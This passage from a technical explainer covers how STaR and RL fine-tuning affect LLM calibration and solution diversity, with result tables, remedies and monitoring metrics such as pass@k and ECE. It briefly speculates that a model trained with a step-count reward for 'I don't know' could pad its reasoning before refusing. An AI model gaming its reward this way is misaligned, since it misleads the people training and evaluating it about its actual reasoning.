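$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

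where acc is the group's accuracy and conf its average confidence. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

STaR might harm calibration because the model never trains on its own failed attempts. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EPICAR* with three rounds of STaR on MATH. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

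EPICAR adds a second training task. The model still imitates only its correct solutions, but it also learns to answer "yes" when shown one of them and "no" when shown one of its incorrect solutions.

| Model | Accuracy: before / STaR / EPICAR | ECE: before / STaR / EPICAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% / 3.5% / 3.3% | 0.841 / 0.838 / 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% / 7.4% / 8.6% | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 |
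| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% / 13.5% / 14.4% | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% / 38.2% / 42.3% | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% / 43.2% / 43.5% | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% / 49.5% / 49.8% | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 |

STaR caused a large increase in ECE for only one of these six models, although Yeom and colleagues say that it consistently worsens calibration. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, STaR improved that model's ECE from 0.364 to 0.099. Both results make sense if STaR simply raised the model's confidence. More confidence would be excessive on MATH, where the model was right 43% of the time. On GSM8K, where it was right about 85% of the time, the original model must have been mostly underconfident, because a model that is wrong on 15% of questions can't have an overconfidence error as large as 0.364.

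EPICAR improved on STaR's calibration for the four larger models but made it worse for the two smallest. EPICAR seems to work only when the model solves enough problems to learn what a correct solution looks like.

The same experiments suggest that STaR can narrow models too. On 500 MATH problems, STaR raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 40.8% to 47.8% with one sampled answer per problem. With voting over 30 samples, the model scored 58.0% before STaR and 57.8% after it, so the advantage disappeared. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, still scored nine points higher after STaR when voting was used.

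### Restarting compared with a fixed reference policy

STaR has no KL penalty. It limits narrowing by starting each round from the original model, which still has all its rare methods, and training only briefly. But the previous round's model generates the training solutions. If that model has stopped using a method, the new training data won't contain it, and longer training will suppress it again.

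APA guards against narrowing through the target probability it sets for each answer. If a whole answer counts as one action and the reward is 1 or 0, a correct answer never has a negative advantage, so its target is never below its original probability. If a rare correct solution has become less likely than it was at the start, APA raises its probability again whenever it appears in a rollout. A wrong answer's target can't fall below 37% of its original probability at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 the limit is only 0.005%, which gives almost no protection.

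Setting λ = 1 protects rare solutions but also limits improvement, since APA then raises a 25% success rate on a problem to only 48%. Replacing the reference policy removes that ceiling, but APA then measures a method that has become rare against its new, lower probability. APA also can't restore a solution that no longer appears in any rollout. These are predictions from the loss, because the main APA experiments measured reward or average accuracy, not pass@k.

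Evidence on KL penalties from other methods is mixed. In *Echo Chamber*, raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01 kept pass@64 stable and preserved some prose solutions, with about the same pass@1. Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.001 to GRPO and got a much lower pass@128. That weight was probably too small to protect variety, since it made little difference in *Echo Chamber* compared with no penalty, but this doesn't explain why it would lower pass@128.

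### Keeping the model's options open

The easiest remedy is to stop training earlier. In Chen and colleagues' run, stopping at epoch 5 would have left pass@256 4.6 points higher and pass@1 0.4 points lower. They also propose estimating how much each problem can still add to pass@k and training less on those that can add little.

B-STaR, a 2024 variant of STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature and the threshold for keeping solutions each round to get enough varied solutions without accepting too many poor ones. Adding randomness at test time is a weaker remedy. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, but its pass@k was still lower than that of the starting model.

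Lost variety can also be recovered after training. Zhou and Li mixed the parameters of some late layers with those from step 50. This raised the share of valid solutions found by a relative 37%, with no loss of pass@1. The method requires keeping early checkpoints, which takes only storage space.

Problems that the model never solves need outside help or easier steps toward them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two in three rounds. In each round they:

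1. Sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find out how hard it was for the current model.
2. Chose 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it just failed to solve in 256, and finetuned it on a teacher's solutions to them.
3. Ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but still mostly solvable.

Across five models and three tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts. The starting models would have solved some of these by chance in another 256 attempts. But chance alone would have produced similar numbers of gains and losses, and the total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, so only 38 cases went from solved to unsolved.

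This is the largest extension of reach among these experiments, but the teacher's solutions may account for much of it, so it does not show what a model can learn from its own samples. Ordinary GRPO also did better than the staged method on two of the three tests with Qwen3-8B.

Some problems will remain too hard for the model, but it can learn to answer "I don't know" to them. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1. The reward for "I don't know" depends on how many reasoning steps come before it. It is 0 at the average length of the initial model's solutions, about 0.63 at one standard deviation above the average, and 0.9 at two. It is negative below the average, which discourages the model from giving up early.

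If a model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average. A model that maximized this reward would answer after an average-length attempt only if p were above 50%, and after an attempt one standard deviation longer only if p were above 81%. As training goes on, the method rewards a refusal only after longer attempts. Zhao and colleagues report that precision, the share of given answers that are right, rose by 10% to 24% on logic, mathematics and planning tasks. The models declined to answer 18% to 36% of the questions. But because the reward counts steps, a model might learn to pad its reasoning before refusing.

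### What to monitor

Average accuracy can't reveal any of these problems. The following measurements can, and all of them should use held-out problems and the same sampling settings each time:

- **Pass@k.** Draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and average $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the problems. With 4 correct samples out of 64, for example, pass@16 is 69%. Track k = 1 and a large k together, and consider stopping when the first levels off and the second falls.
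- **Problems gained and lost.** *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the starting model solved and the trained model no longer does. A stable pass@k can hide equal numbers of gains and losses.
- **Distinct correct solutions.** Count the different methods among the correct samples, for instance by comparing their lists of equations. This number can fall well before pass@k does, because a problem stays solved until its last working method disappears.
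- **Calibration.** Measure ECE on at least one easy and one hard set, and check whether confidence is too high or too low, since ECE alone doesn't give the direction.
- **KL divergence from the starting model.** Average the difference in log probability between the trained and starting models over the trained model's own samples. STaR doesn't use this number in training, but it is just as easy to measure there. A sharp rise without a gain in accuracy is a reason to read the samples.
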